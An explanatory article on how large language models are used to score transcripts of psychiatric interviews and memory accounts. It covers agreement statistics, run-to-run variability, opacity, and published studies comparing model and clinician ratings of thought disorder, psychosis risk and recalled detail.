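# Large language models as raters of speech transcripts: reliability, opacity and clinical validation

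## How a language model rates a transcript, and how agreement is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which word or word fragment is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Researchers and clinicians now use LLMs to rate transcripts of interviews, therapy sessions and accounts of remembered events. They supply a transcript and written scoring rules, called a rubric, and the model returns a score for some quality of what the person said, such as its coherence, its level of detail, its emotion or the severity of the symptoms in it. A model used this way is called an LLM rater.

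Trained people used to rate transcripts and recordings by following a manual, and a second rater usually scored a share of the recordings to check whether the two agreed. Human coding is slow and expensive, which *A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research* (Abdurahman, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues, 2025) gives as a main reason for using a model instead. Researchers still check the ratings in much the same way, by comparing the model's scores with a human's and reporting a number for the agreement. The meaning of that number depends on how the scores were produced and which statistic the researchers chose.

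### From recording to stored score

A clinic might want a ten-minute interview, in which a woman describes her past two weeks, rated for low mood from 1 (none) to 7 (severe). A typist or a speech-recognition program first transcribes the recording. The transcript keeps her words but loses tone, loudness and tempo, and it includes pauses only if the transcriber marks them. A cheerful "I'm fine" and an "I'm fine" after four seconds of silence can therefore look identical. Transcribers also decide whether to keep the ums, repetitions and broken-off sentences, which may be a good part of the evidence for a rating of coherence. If the human raters heard the recording but the model received only the text, some of the disagreement between them comes from this difference in evidence rather than from differences in judgement.

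Next someone writes the prompt, the text given to the model, which contains the rubric, the transcript, a request for an answer in a fixed form and perhaps a few scored examples. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) tried five wordings of the request on depression interviews. These included instructions to complete a questionnaire on the patient's behalf, to rate as an experienced psychiatrist would, and to count only symptoms that the patient explicitly reported. If a patient never mentions her sleep, the model rates it as normal under the explicit-reports wording, while the psychiatrist wording leaves the model to infer a rating. Lin also had to decide whether to give the model the patient's words alone or include the interviewer's questions. Formatting can matter too. Abdurahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing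 the separators and spacing in the answer template shifted accuracy by 76 percentage points.

The model outputs a probability for every possible next word fragment. Suppose it assigns 0.1 to "2", 0.6 to "3" and 0.3 to "4". The clinic's software can store the most likely answer, 3, or the probability-weighted average, 3.2. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) lists both methods and two others, fine-tuning and pairwise comparison. Fine-tuning means training the model further on scored examples. In pairwise comparison, the model picks which of two transcripts shows more of the quality being rated, and the software builds a scale from many such choices. Pairwise comparisons are more stable when the prompt or the model changes. Direct scores tend to avoid the ends of the scale, which is a problem in a clinic because the most severe cases are at one end.

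Often the software neither takes the top answer nor averages; it draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature then controls how much chance enters. If the model gives option *i* a raw score z(i), the probability of drawing that option at temperature T is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), summed over all options j.

The lower T is, the more the probability concentrates on the most likely option. At zero the software always takes that option, but the same transcript can still get different answers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that with the temperature at zero gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave different outputs to identical requests about a quarter of the time, and llama3.1-8b, a small model from Meta, less than a tenth of the time. Those figures count any difference in the text, and a one-digit score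 has less room to vary than a paragraph. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how such differences can arise. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a result, and on a shared server that order depends on how many requests the machine is processing together. When two answers are almost tied, this small difference can change which one the software picks, so the woman's score can depend on how busy the provider is.

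Much published advice tells researchers to set the temperature low, but several recent closed models (those available only through the provider's service) no longer allow this. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* states that the service ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7, and a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message showing that only the default value of 1 is accepted. Researchers can still run the same request several times and average the results. Abdurahman and colleagues recommend this anyway, and ask researchers to report the spread as well as the mean. They also warn against batching, or sending several transcripts in one request to save money, because the other transcripts in the request can affect a transcript's score.

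Last, the software has to extract the number from the model's reply and handle replies that break the rules. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of essay scoring, used a rule fixed in advance to move off-scale scores to the nearest permitted value, and kept the originals. The clinic's database then holds a single score, such as 4, produced by a particular configuration of model version, prompt, answer format, settings, number of runs, software and transcription. Lin found that scores varied more with the choice of model than with the patient, and argues that changing any part of this configuration makes a new instrument.

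### Formulas, trained models and LLM raters

Software scored transcripts long before LLMs did. The oldest approach uses a formula to compute a feature, such as the number of words per sentence or the share of words that appear in a dictionary of negative emotion. Anyone with the text and the formula can get the same value. It is less clear what the value means, since a simple word count treats "I wasn't sad at all" as evidence of sadness.

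Researchers can also train a model on several hundred transcripts that people have already rated, adjusting it until its output reproduces the ratings. The model learns the raters' scale, along with their habits and errors, and may do badly on speakers unlike those in the training set.

An LLM rater in the ordinary sense has not been fitted in this way. The rubric takes the place of the training data, so the rater is quick to set up for a new quality. Abdurahman and colleagues note that this approach often performs as well as or better than the alternatives, though they also say dictionary methods are easier to interpret and replicate. However, nothing in the procedure ties the model's 4 to a human's 4, so the model may rank people just as a human would and still use the scale quite differently.

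### Agreement with a human rater

Suppose a human and an LLM rater each score five people on the seven-point scale, and the clinic offers a follow-up appointment to anyone who scores 4 or more.

| Person | Human score | Model score | Human flags | Model flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | no | no |
| B | 2 | 4 | no | yes |
| C | 3 | 5 | no | yes |
| D | 4 | 6 | yes | yes |
| E | 5 | 7 | yes | yes |

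Studies most often report the Pearson correlation, r, which measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two raters' averages. Because the formula uses only distances from each rater's own average, adding 2 to every score does not change r. Both raters' distances are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so r is 10/√(10 × 10) = 1.00, which is perfect agreement by this measure. But the clinic would see two people using the human's scores and four using the model's. The average gap between a rater and the reference, 2 points here, is called the rater's offset.

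The intraclass correlation (ICC) can take the offset into account. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write each score as a sum of four parts: the overall mean, the person's true distance from it, the rater's bias, and noise. The absolute-agreement ICC is the variance between people divided by the total:

ICC (absolute agreement) = person variance / (person variance + rater variance + noise variance)

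In the example, the person variance is 2.5, the offset produces a rater variance of 2, and there is no noise, so the ICC is 2.5/4.5, or about 0.56. The consistency ICC leaves the rater variance out of the denominator, so it is 1.00. Liljequist and colleagues advise reporting both versions when raters differ in level, because the gap between the two values shows the bias. If a paper reports "the ICC" without naming the version, readers can't tell whether it accounts for differences in level between raters.

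Any ICC also depends on who was in the sample. If the five people had true scores of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 on a longer scale, and the model again scored everyone 2 points too high, the person variance would be 62.5 and the absolute-agreement ICC would be 62.5/64.5, or 0.97, although the model's error is the same size as before. So a study that mixes severely ill patients with healthy volunteers will tend to report better agreement than a clinic would find among similar patients.

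For categories such as flag and no flag, the usual statistic is kappa, which *Judge's Verdict* (2025) defines as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed share of agreement and Pₑ the share that chance would produce given how often each rater uses each category. The human and the model agree on three people of five, so Pₒ is 0.60. The human flags 40 percent and the model 80 percent, so Pₑ is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and kappa is 0.29. Correcting for chance matters most when a category is rare. If two raters each flag five transcripts in a hundred and only two of those coincide, they agree on 94 percent of the transcripts, with a kappa of 0.37.

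Real raters can diverge in much the same way as this invented pair. In Sunkavalli's study, twelve LLM raters scored 977 Portuguese-language school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by as much as 219 points. The statistic a study should report depends on how the scores will be used. Consistency may be enough if researchers only want to rank people, but, as *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out, raters must also agree on the level if researchers select everyone above a set score.

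### Consistency and validity

Self-consistency is how closely an LLM rater agrees with itself when the same configuration scores the same transcript several times. Researchers measure it by computing an ICC or kappa over the repeats. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, liken this to asking one human coder to code the same material twice. They add a test in which software rewords the prompt without changing its meaning, and treat agreement across the rewordings as the counterpart of agreement between different coders. A model's scores can be consistent across repeats but vary across rewordings. Barrie and colleagues acknowledge that scores can also be consistent on both tests and still be wrong every time.

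Averaging repeated runs does not correct an error that every run shares. Sunkavalli found that one or two runs were enough for a dependability of 0.80, on a scale where 1 means perfectly reproducible. Yet on three of four sets of English essays, the LLM raters' scores still differed more from a human's scores than a second trained human's did.

Internal consistency concerns the items of a scale and says nothing about repeats. A depression questionnaire may have eight items, and Cronbach's alpha shows how strongly they rise and fall together. For k items,

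α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

A related coefficient, omega, allows some items to reflect the common quality more strongly than others. When patients fill in a questionnaire themselves, a high alpha is modest evidence that the items reflect a common quality. It is weaker evidence with an LLM rater, because one general impression of the transcript can influence the scores on all eight items, an effect psychologists call halo. Lin's raters had a median alpha of 0.91, but their alphas were unrelated to their accuracy. Sunkavalli halved the halo effect by scoring each quality in a separate request.

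None of this shows whether the score measures what it is named for, which is the question of construct validity. A score labelled "depression" might instead track how long someone talks, or how much distress of any kind comes up. *Rating the Raters* (2026) belongs to a growing body of work that treats LLM evaluation as a measurement problem in this sense. Researchers gather evidence of validity by checking whether the score relates more closely to other measures of depression than to measures of neighbouring conditions, and whether it changes when they alter only the relevant content of a transcript. Agreement with human raters is also evidence, but only to the extent that the human ratings are valid.

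Criterion validity is how well a score relates to an independent measure or outcome, such as a questionnaire the patient filled in, a diagnosis from a separate interview, or a relapse within the year. A human rating of the same transcript is a weak criterion because both raters depend on the same words. Even a strong relation to a good criterion does not show that the score measures the intended construct. For example, the number of words in an interview might help predict a diagnosis of schizophrenia, because some patients say very little, but it does not measure coherence.

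### The ceiling that human error sets

Human ratings contain error, and the error limits how well any model can appear to do. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the relation, which *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives in this form:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Reliability here means the share of the variance in a set of scores that reflects real differences between people. If two instruments measure exactly the same quality, the true correlation between them is 1, and the highest correlation to expect between their scores is the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

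If a single human rater has a reliability of 0.50, a model that measures exactly the right thing with no random error would correlate with that rater at √0.50, or 0.71. The remaining 0.29 reflects the rater's error, not the model's. Averaging the scores of four such raters, if their errors are independent, raises the reliability of the reference to 0.80 and the flawless model's correlation with it to 0.89. This is why careful studies often use an average of several human ratings as the reference.

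The same arithmetic weakens the popular claim that a model agrees with humans better than humans agree with each other. Two raters with a reliability of 0.50 correlate with each other at only 0.50. Suppose a mediocre model has no random error and a true correlation of 0.80 with the quality being rated, so that it misses 36 percent of the real variance. Its correlation with the four-person average is 0.80 × 0.89, or about 0.72. This is well above the human figure, largely because the model is compared with an average while each human is compared with one other person. A fair test would compare both the model and one human with the same average, leaving that human's ratings out of it.

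Researchers sometimes rearrange the formula to estimate the true correlation, but the accuracy of the result depends on the reliability estimate they use. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a meta-analysis of attractiveness ratings, corrects an observed correlation of 0.70 to 0.96 with one published estimate of reliability and to 0.83 with another. The formula also assumes that the two raters' errors are unrelated. If a transcript omits a spoken "not", the omission may mislead both the human and the model, and their shared mistake then counts as agreement.

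### Three kinds of opacity

People who call LLM raters opaque may be complaining of quite different things, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

One complaint is that researchers and companies disclose too little about the models they use. A study may name "GPT-4" but omit the version, the prompt or the number of runs, and a company may sell a score without revealing anything about the model that produced it. Providers can also keep the training data secret, so outsiders can't rule out that the model was trained on a public collection of interviews and their scores. Publishing this information removes this kind of opacity. Abdurahman and colleagues ask researchers to report the exact prompt, code and settings, the full version name ("gpt-4-0125-preview", where many authors would write "gpt-4-turbo") and the date of use.

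A second complaint is that, even with full disclosure, nobody can tell from the model why it gave a transcript a 4. A small model still has billions of weights, the numbers set during training. A model asked to explain its score produces more text, which may or may not describe the calculation behind the score. Abdurahman and colleagues compare sharing a model's weights to sharing the coding manual used by human raters. Both allow others to replicate the ratings, but researchers cannot dispute a weight the way they can dispute a sentence in a manual. Human judgement is not transparent either, but the quirks of four human raters partly cancel out, whereas a single LLM applies its own quirks to every transcript. Because researchers cannot interpret the model's workings, they have to test how its scores respond to deliberate changes in the text.

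Providers of closed models update them often and, according to Abdurahman and colleagues, typically do not disclose every change. A clinic that sends the same transcript and prompt in March and September may therefore get scores from two different models. Some providers offer snapshots, which are dated versions under a fixed name, but do not guarantee how long they will remain available. A clinic can avoid the problem by using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and keep, and also keeping the software that runs it. This does not make the model easier to interpret, but the model will give the same transcript very nearly the same score in five years.

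## Coherence: rating disordered thought in schizophrenia

People with schizophrenia sometimes speak in ways that are hard to follow. Someone asked how to do the laundry might start with separating whites from colours, go from colours to a football team's shirts, and end up talking about a bus driver. Psychiatrists call this formal thought disorder. "Formal" refers to how one idea leads to the next, so a person can describe a delusion in orderly sentences and show no formal thought disorder. Clinicians have to infer the disorder from speech, so it is an obvious candidate for rating from a transcript.

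Disordered thought also occurs outside schizophrenia. *Linking spontaneous speech, cognition, and psychopathology across affective and psychotic disorders* gives rates of up to 81 percent in both schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, up to 53 percent in major depression, and 6 percent in healthy people. A coherence rating therefore describes how someone speaks and is not a diagnosis.

Clinicians usually fill in a rating scale after an interview. The Thought, Language and Communication scale (TLC), developed by the psychiatrist Nancy Andreasen, covers "positive" signs such as derailment (sliding from one idea to a loosely related one) and tangentiality (drifting away from the question), and "negative" signs such as saying very little. A newer scale, the Thought and Language Disorder scale (TALD), covers many of the same signs under partly different names. *Analysis of conceptual overlap among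 formal thought disorder rating scales in psychosis* points out that logorrhoea in the TALD is roughly the same as pressured speech in the TLC. Two LLM raters that score "thought disorder" may therefore measure slightly different things if their rubrics come from different scales.

### Coherence as similarity between words

Researchers tried to automate these ratings well before LLMs. In 2007 Elvevåg and colleagues used latent semantic analysis, which turns each word into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers computed from the texts in which the word appears. Words that turn up in similar contexts get similar vectors. The software compares two vectors a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

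similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ²)

In an invented example with two-number vectors, "soap" is (4, 1), "washing" is (3, 2) and "bus" is (1, 4). The similarity is then 0.94 between soap and washing, and 0.47 between soap and bus. The software makes such comparisons across a spoken answer and treats low similarity as a sign of incoherence. *Automated scoring of the Thought and Language Disorder Scale in schizophrenia* (Iannotta, Ceparano and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2007 measures distinguished patients from healthy volunteers with an accuracy of about 80 to 82 percent.

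High similarity does not always mean coherence, since someone who repeated one sentence over and over would get the highest possible score. Van der Zande, van Cranenburgh and Tsiwah (2026), in *From thought to language*, removed repeated words from their transcripts because the repeats would have inflated the similarity scores. They also found that both patients and healthy controls showed lower similarity between neighbouring words when asked about themselves than when asked how things were going. Researchers who put one question to patients and another to controls could easily mistake the effect of the question for an effect of illness.

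Van der Zande and colleagues could barely tell people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders from controls using similarity measures alone. Their two trained classifiers were right 54 and 61 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Mistral Small 3, an open-weight LLM, classified the same transcripts correctly 64 to 65 percent of the time. However, it put almost every answer from people with high TLC scores in the schizophrenia group. Most patients in this sample had only mild thought disorder, so a model that rated their speech correctly would still have got many diagnoses wrong.

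### Cinderella and the laundry

Pugh, Chandler and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing dimensions of thought disorder with large language models*, tried the narrower task of reproducing human ratings of particular answers. They reused recordings from the 2007 study, in which 26 patients with schizophrenia and 25 healthy controls told the story of Cinderella and explained how to do laundry (one control has no Cinderella story). Two experts, who did not know which speakers were patients, had scored the transcripts from 1 to 7 for coherence, content and tangentiality, with higher scores for more disordered speech. The experts agreed closely, with ICCs of 0.85 for coherence, 0.97 for content and 0.94 for tangentiality. The average of their scores served as the human reference rating.

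Pugh and colleagues gave the experts' rubric and each transcript to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's open-weight Llama 3, all since superseded. For comparison, they trained a conventional statistical model on features from earlier research, including word-vector measures. They fitted it to all the transcripts but one, predicted the experts' rating of the one left out, and repeated this for every transcript. The table gives the Pearson correlations between the models' ratings and the experts'. The LLMs were run at temperature zero.

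| Rater | Cinderella: coherence | Cinderella: content | Cinderella: tangentiality | Laundry: coherence | Laundry: content | Laundry: tangentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The LLMs did better on the laundry transcripts than on the Cinderella stories, and they outperformed the older method in every comparison except tangentiality in the Cinderella stories. The older method was at a disadvantage because about fifty transcripts are very few to train on. Pugh and colleagues acknowledge this. They also chose not to improve its features after seeing the results, because that would have made its accuracy look better than it was.

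Fifty people can't pin these correlations down very precisely. Take Llama 3's 0.57 for coherence in the Cinderella stories. The standard way to get a confidence interval is to transform r into a quantity z whose sampling error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = 0.648, with standard error 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√47 = 0.146

The 95 percent interval for z is 0.648 ± 1.96 × 0.146, or 0.362 to 0.933, which converts to correlations of 0.35 to 0.73. The model's ratings would share about an eighth of their variance with the experts' ratings at the low end and more than half at the high end. The same calculation for the older method's correlation of 0.60 on tangentiality gives 0.39 to 0.75, so chance could easily explain its one advantage over the LLMs, as well as most of the differences between the three LLMs.

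Error in the human ratings explains little of the shortfall. If 0.85 is the reliability of the experts' averaged coherence scores, a flawless model would correlate with them at √0.85, or 0.92. If it is the reliability of a single expert, the maximum is higher. The sample also mixes patients with healthy controls, which tends to raise correlations. On these figures, the experts agreed with each other far better than any model agreed with them. This contradicts the review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, which reports that these models "match experts" on all three qualities.

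The human ratings are themselves an imperfect target. The patients also had a separate clinical interview, which was scored on the TLC. The experts' coherence ratings correlated with those TLC scores at 0.59 for Cinderella and 0.64 for the laundry task, but their tangentiality ratings for the laundry task correlated at only 0.17. A model that matched those tangentiality ratings exactly would therefore have revealed little about how disordered a patient seemed in the clinic. Perhaps explaining a washing machine gives people too few chances to wander off the subject.

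### Consistency without accuracy

At temperature zero, Llama 3's two runs correlated perfectly with each other on both tasks and all three qualities, but its correlations with the experts ranged from 0.39 to 0.71. The lowest was for the content of the Cinderella stories, where the experts agreed with each other at 0.97. A correlation of 0.39 leaves about 85 percent of the variance unshared, so Llama 3's content ratings were very reliable but mostly measured something other than what the experts meant by content. Pugh and colleagues measured accuracy by Pearson correlation, which also doesn't show whether the model's scores were consistently higher or lower than the experts'.

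Raising the temperature made the oldest model, GPT-3.5, much less consistent than the others. The average correlation between two of its runs was at least 0.96 at temperature 0 and only 0.32 at temperature 1, the default. GPT-4's correlation fell from about 0.97 to between 0.82 and 0.88, while Llama 3's stayed at 0.94 or above. Pugh and colleagues found this worrying because many published studies did not report the temperature and had presumably used the default.

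They then had each model rate the coherence of every Cinderella story 25 times. At temperature 1, the highest and lowest scores for the same story differed by an average of 2.4 points on a seven-point scale for GPT-3.5, 1.2 for GPT-4 and 0.5 for Llama 3. The average of GPT-3.5's 25 scores correlated better with the experts' ratings than any of its single runs did. Averaging GPT-4's runs at temperature 1 gave the highest correlation, 0.64. Averaging helped Llama 3 least because its runs hardly differed.

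Pugh and colleagues call this a tradeoff between accuracy and consistency. A likely explanation is that 25 runs at temperature zero give almost the same answer, so averaging them adds little. At a higher temperature, the average comes close to the probability-weighted score, which can separate a story on the border between 3 and 4 from a clear 3. The tradeoff applies to single runs, because an average of 25 is fairly stable even when individual runs vary. The gain in accuracy was modest. GPT-4 had already reached 0.59 at temperature zero, and with 50 people a difference of 0.05 is hard to distinguish from chance.

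### Ten models and 108 clinicians

A psychiatric interview is harder to rate than a retold fairy tale because the clinician has to judge dozens of symptoms at once. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on this task at the Central Institute of Mental Health in Mannheim. A trained actor improvised a patient with depression, one with mania and one with schizophrenia in German interviews of 24 to 33 minutes. Raters marked each of 100 symptoms as absent, present or not assessable, using the AMDP system, a symptom catalogue common in German-speaking psychiatry. The reference was the unanimous rating of three senior psychiatrists who had helped write the current AMDP manual and spent about three hours on each video.

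The comparison group was 108 clinicians from three German hospitals. Of these, 71 percent were doctors still in specialist training, and the group's median experience in psychiatry was three years. The clinicians watched the video and had 15 minutes after it ended to finish the form, while the models received only a corrected transcript.

| Interview | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians, mean | Clinicians, range |
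|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.36–0.89 |
| Mania | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.37–0.83 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.36–0.79 |

These figures are the share of the 100 symptoms on which a rater matched the senior psychiatrists, uncorrected for chance. GPT-5.1, one of the two best models, scored 0.72 overall against the clinicians' 0.68, which put it at the 64th percentile. None of the three differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Lenz and colleagues warn that they picked the best of many combinations of model and settings on the same three interviews, which inflates the best score. The average model scored 0.61 under the same conditions, below the clinicians.

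GPT-5.1's score was also a majority vote over three runs, while each clinician worked alone. When Lenz and colleagues pooled the clinicians by taking their most common answer to each item, the pooled answers were wrong on 69 of the 300 items and the model's on 84. The model therefore did slightly better than a typical junior clinician but worse than the pooled clinicians.

Clinicians tended to rate symptoms "absent" or "present" when the senior psychiatrists thought the interview gave too little information to decide, while GPT-5.1 more often answered "not assessable" for symptoms that were absent. Much of this was because the model did not see the video. Nine of the 100 symptoms, such as mannerisms and blunted affect, depend on watching the patient, and the model got all nine wrong in the schizophrenia interview. Excluding them raised its accuracy there from 0.60 to 0.66. However, the schizophrenia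 interview was also the hardest for the clinicians, who had the video.

Lenz and colleagues then simulated using the model as a tiebreaker for the 35.5 percent of ratings on which pairs of clinicians disagreed. GPT-5.1 was right 69 percent of the time for depression, 71 percent for mania and 52 percent for schizophrenia. Board-certified clinicians did worse on depression (63 percent) and mania (68 percent) but better on schizophrenia (59 percent), though only three of them rated the schizophrenia video. They are a better comparison than picking one of the two clinicians at random, which was right 41 to 46 percent of the time. A random pick can't be right more than half the time on average, because at most one of two clinicians who disagree is right.

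### What an ICC near 0.75 means

Studies of real patients have reported figures that sound higher. Two of them used the same international cohort of young people at high risk of psychosis. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores in Patients At-Risk*, Chen, Horga and Escola (2026) gave interview transcripts to OpenAI's o3-mini and asked it to fill in the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, which has 24 symptoms scored from 1 to 7. They compared its scores with those the research team had given the same patients on the same day, from an assessment the model did not see. The ICC was 0.73 on 374 English transcripts of a semi-structured interview about psychotic symptoms. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model approaches the reliability of human raters.

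The ICC they report is a version for the average of several ratings, and it ignores offsets. With two raters, the model and the human, it describes how reliable the average of their two scores would be. A clinic that uses the model instead of a human needs the figure for a single rating:

single-rating ICC = 0.73 / (2 − 0.73) = 0.57

This is almost the same as the study's Pearson correlation of 0.58. The human benchmark was an ICC of 0.70 from a single 1993 study, which did not specify which version of the ICC it used. If the 1993 figure was for single ratings, the model fell well short of it.

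Chen and colleagues also report concordance, the share of ratings within one point of the human's. The median across symptoms was 0.84, against 0.83 in the 1993 study. Concordance was higher, at 0.88, when the model rated symptoms from open-ended conversations, even though it underestimated the total score by ten points and its ratings correlated with the human's at only 0.39. Most symptoms in this group are mild or absent. The average total is 38, or about 1.6 per symptom, so a rater who gave every symptom a 2 would usually be within a point.

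Conceptual disorganisation, the item closest to coherence, was one of three that did not meet the study's concordance threshold on the semi-structured interviews. The model scored it too high, possibly because anyone's speech looks disorganised when a transcriber types out every false start, but the study did not test this.

*Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk for Schizophrenia* (2025), a preprint, reports that a model scored a new visit more accurately when it also had the previous transcript and score, which matters for clinics that want to track patients over time. Among 153 patients with at least two visits, the model's typical error with this history was 6.3 points, compared with 7.2 points for simply repeating the previous score. With only the new transcript, the model did worse than repeating the score. Seemingly harmless changes in the prompt's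 wording could also strongly affect the scores. The model needed the full scale manual in its prompt because it could not reliably list the 24 symptoms without it. The Mannheim models, by contrast, did slightly worse on average with the symptom definitions than without them, so there seems to be no general rule about how much of a manual to include.

Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, ran eleven open-weight models on the first half hour of interviews with 373 people from the cohort. The symptom severity ratings of the two largest models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-Next, agreed with those of the study's trained researchers at ICCs of 0.74 and 0.77. Trained raters had agreed with each other at 0.79 to 0.88 on two older interviews of the same type. Zhu and colleagues note that including healthy controls, who were about a fifth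 of the participants, makes agreement easier.

Llama 3.3 identified 93 percent of the cases that met the criteria for high risk, but also flagged 42 percent of those that did not. Two experts reviewed the 15 ratings furthest from the researchers' and found that in eight, the model had rated an ordinary reaction as a symptom. For example, it might score someone as suspicious for worrying about bullies. In two others, the experts preferred the model's rating because nothing in the transcript supported the researcher's score.

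These ICCs also mostly cover symptoms that people can report themselves, such as hearing voices, on which Llama 3.3 did best (ICC 0.86). Only one of the fifteen symptom areas was disorganised communication. Agreement near 0.75 across the whole interview is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge coherence.

Iannotta and colleagues tested coherence more directly. Two psychiatrists in Naples interviewed 33 patients with schizophrenia and rated them on the TALD, and an LLM scored the recordings on the same scale. The absolute-agreement ICC for the total score was 0.84, with a wide confidence interval (0.42 to 0.94). Agreement was high for derailment (kappa 0.86), moderate for tangentiality (0.63) and poor for logorrhoea (0.25), which few patients showed. The model scored patients higher than the psychiatrists did. The difference is 1.6 points according to the paper's overall averages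 but 3.6 according to its averages for the two patient groups, because the psychiatrists' overall average is inconsistent with their group averages. Iannotta and colleagues suggest that the higher scores might reflect greater sensitivity to subtle disturbances. The model could equally be over-scoring, and the study has no outside criterion to distinguish the two explanations. Other researchers cannot repeat the test because the paper does not name the model or describe its training data.

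### Other languages and dialects

All the Cinderella and laundry transcripts were in English. Chen and colleagues also tried o3-mini on more than 120 transcripts in six other languages, mostly Spanish and Korean, with the instructions still in English. On the semi-structured interviews, the correlation with the human scores was 0.54, close to the 0.58 for English. On open conversations, the correlation was higher for the other languages (0.53) than for English, but the model underestimated the total by 10.4 points in English, 6.9 in Korean and 4.8 in Spanish. A cut-off chosen for English speakers would therefore correspond to a different human score for Spanish speakers. The patients and the human raters also differed between countries, so language alone may not explain the differences in underestimation.

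Dialects have had less attention. Zhu and colleagues used only English interviews and compared groups by ethnicity, first language and site, but not by dialect. Differences by ethnicity were small. The rate at which the model flagged a symptom differed by 8 percentage points between native English speakers and other speakers. Sites varied more. At over half of them, the share of real symptoms that the model detected differed by more than 10 percentage points from that in Melbourne, the largest site, though some of those sites had few cases. The differences could come from local speech, how interviewers asked their questions or how researchers scored the answers, and the study can't separate these causes.

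He, Kirdun and colleagues (2026) covered the widest range of language varieties, but they used sound rather than transcripts. In *Predicting PANSS symptoms in schizophrenia spectrum disorders using speech only*, they trained models on recordings of 453 patients at ten sites, including speakers of Swiss German and Chilean Spanish. For conceptual disorganisation, scored from 1 to 7, the typical error per patient was 1.1 points. They describe results for the less-studied languages and variants as comparable to the rest. But in seven of the eleven patient groups, the clinicians' scores had a standard deviation below 1.1, so guessing the group's average for every patient in those groups would have been at least as accurate. The models were also less accurate for patients with more severe symptoms.

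## Detail: counting what people recall and describe

Raters can count details, whereas they have to judge coherence as a whole. Memory researchers count the details in a person's account of a past event, and speech therapists count the informative words in a description of a picture. The rater still has to decide where one detail ends and the next begins, and which details qualify. Researchers who test LLMs on this task often compare only the totals, which can match even when the model and the human have counted different things.

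### The Autobiographical Interview

Brian Levine and colleagues developed the Autobiographical Interview to study how memory changes with age. An interviewer asks someone to describe one event from a particular time and place and then prompts for more. A rater follows a manual to divide the transcript into details. Van Genugten and Schacter (2024) explain in *Automated scoring of the autobiographical interview with natural language processing* that each new piece of information about the event generally counts as one detail. For example, "he had a hat" contains one detail, and "he had a brown hat" contains two.

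The rater then sorts the details into internal and external. Internal details belong to the event itself and include what happened, where and when, who was there, and what the person saw, thought or felt. External details are mostly general facts, other events and remarks such as an apology for coughing. Laboratories differ on how to treat repetitions. Van Genugten and Schacter describe them as external, while *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes* leaves them out of both counts, so a prompt for an LLM rater has to specify how to handle them.

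The sorting matters because groups can differ on one count and not the other. Levine and colleagues found that older adults gave fewer internal details than young adults about events more than a year old, but just as many external ones. *Taking stock of the past* (Lockrow, Setton and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the interview in 352 healthy adults and found high agreement between trained raters. However, scoring typically takes ten minutes per memory and each participant supplies several, so many studies have had only about 30 people.

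### A trained model and GPT-4

Van Genugten and Schacter automated the sorting but skipped the division into details. They fine-tuned distilBERT, a small language model, on sentences that people had already scored. The model puts each sentence into one of four classes, according to whether 0, 50, 75 or 100 percent of its content is internal. A 12-word sentence in the 75 percent class adds nine internal words and three external words to the totals. Word counts can stand in for detail counts because the two are closely related. Across the datasets, the number of internal details correlated at 0.86 to 0.98 with the number of words in the internal passages, and the correlations for external details were almost the same.

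Each of the five datasets, which came from different studies, was the test set for a model trained on the other four. The table gives the correlations between the model's word totals and the human raters' detail counts.

| Material | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Memories in writing | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Memories cued by pictures | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Memories cued by music | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Imagined future events, older adults | 0.77 | 0.61 |
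| Imagined future events, young adults | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Creative writing | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The external scores for imagined events were much less accurate for young adults than for older adults, which is a problem because researchers often use the method to compare age groups.

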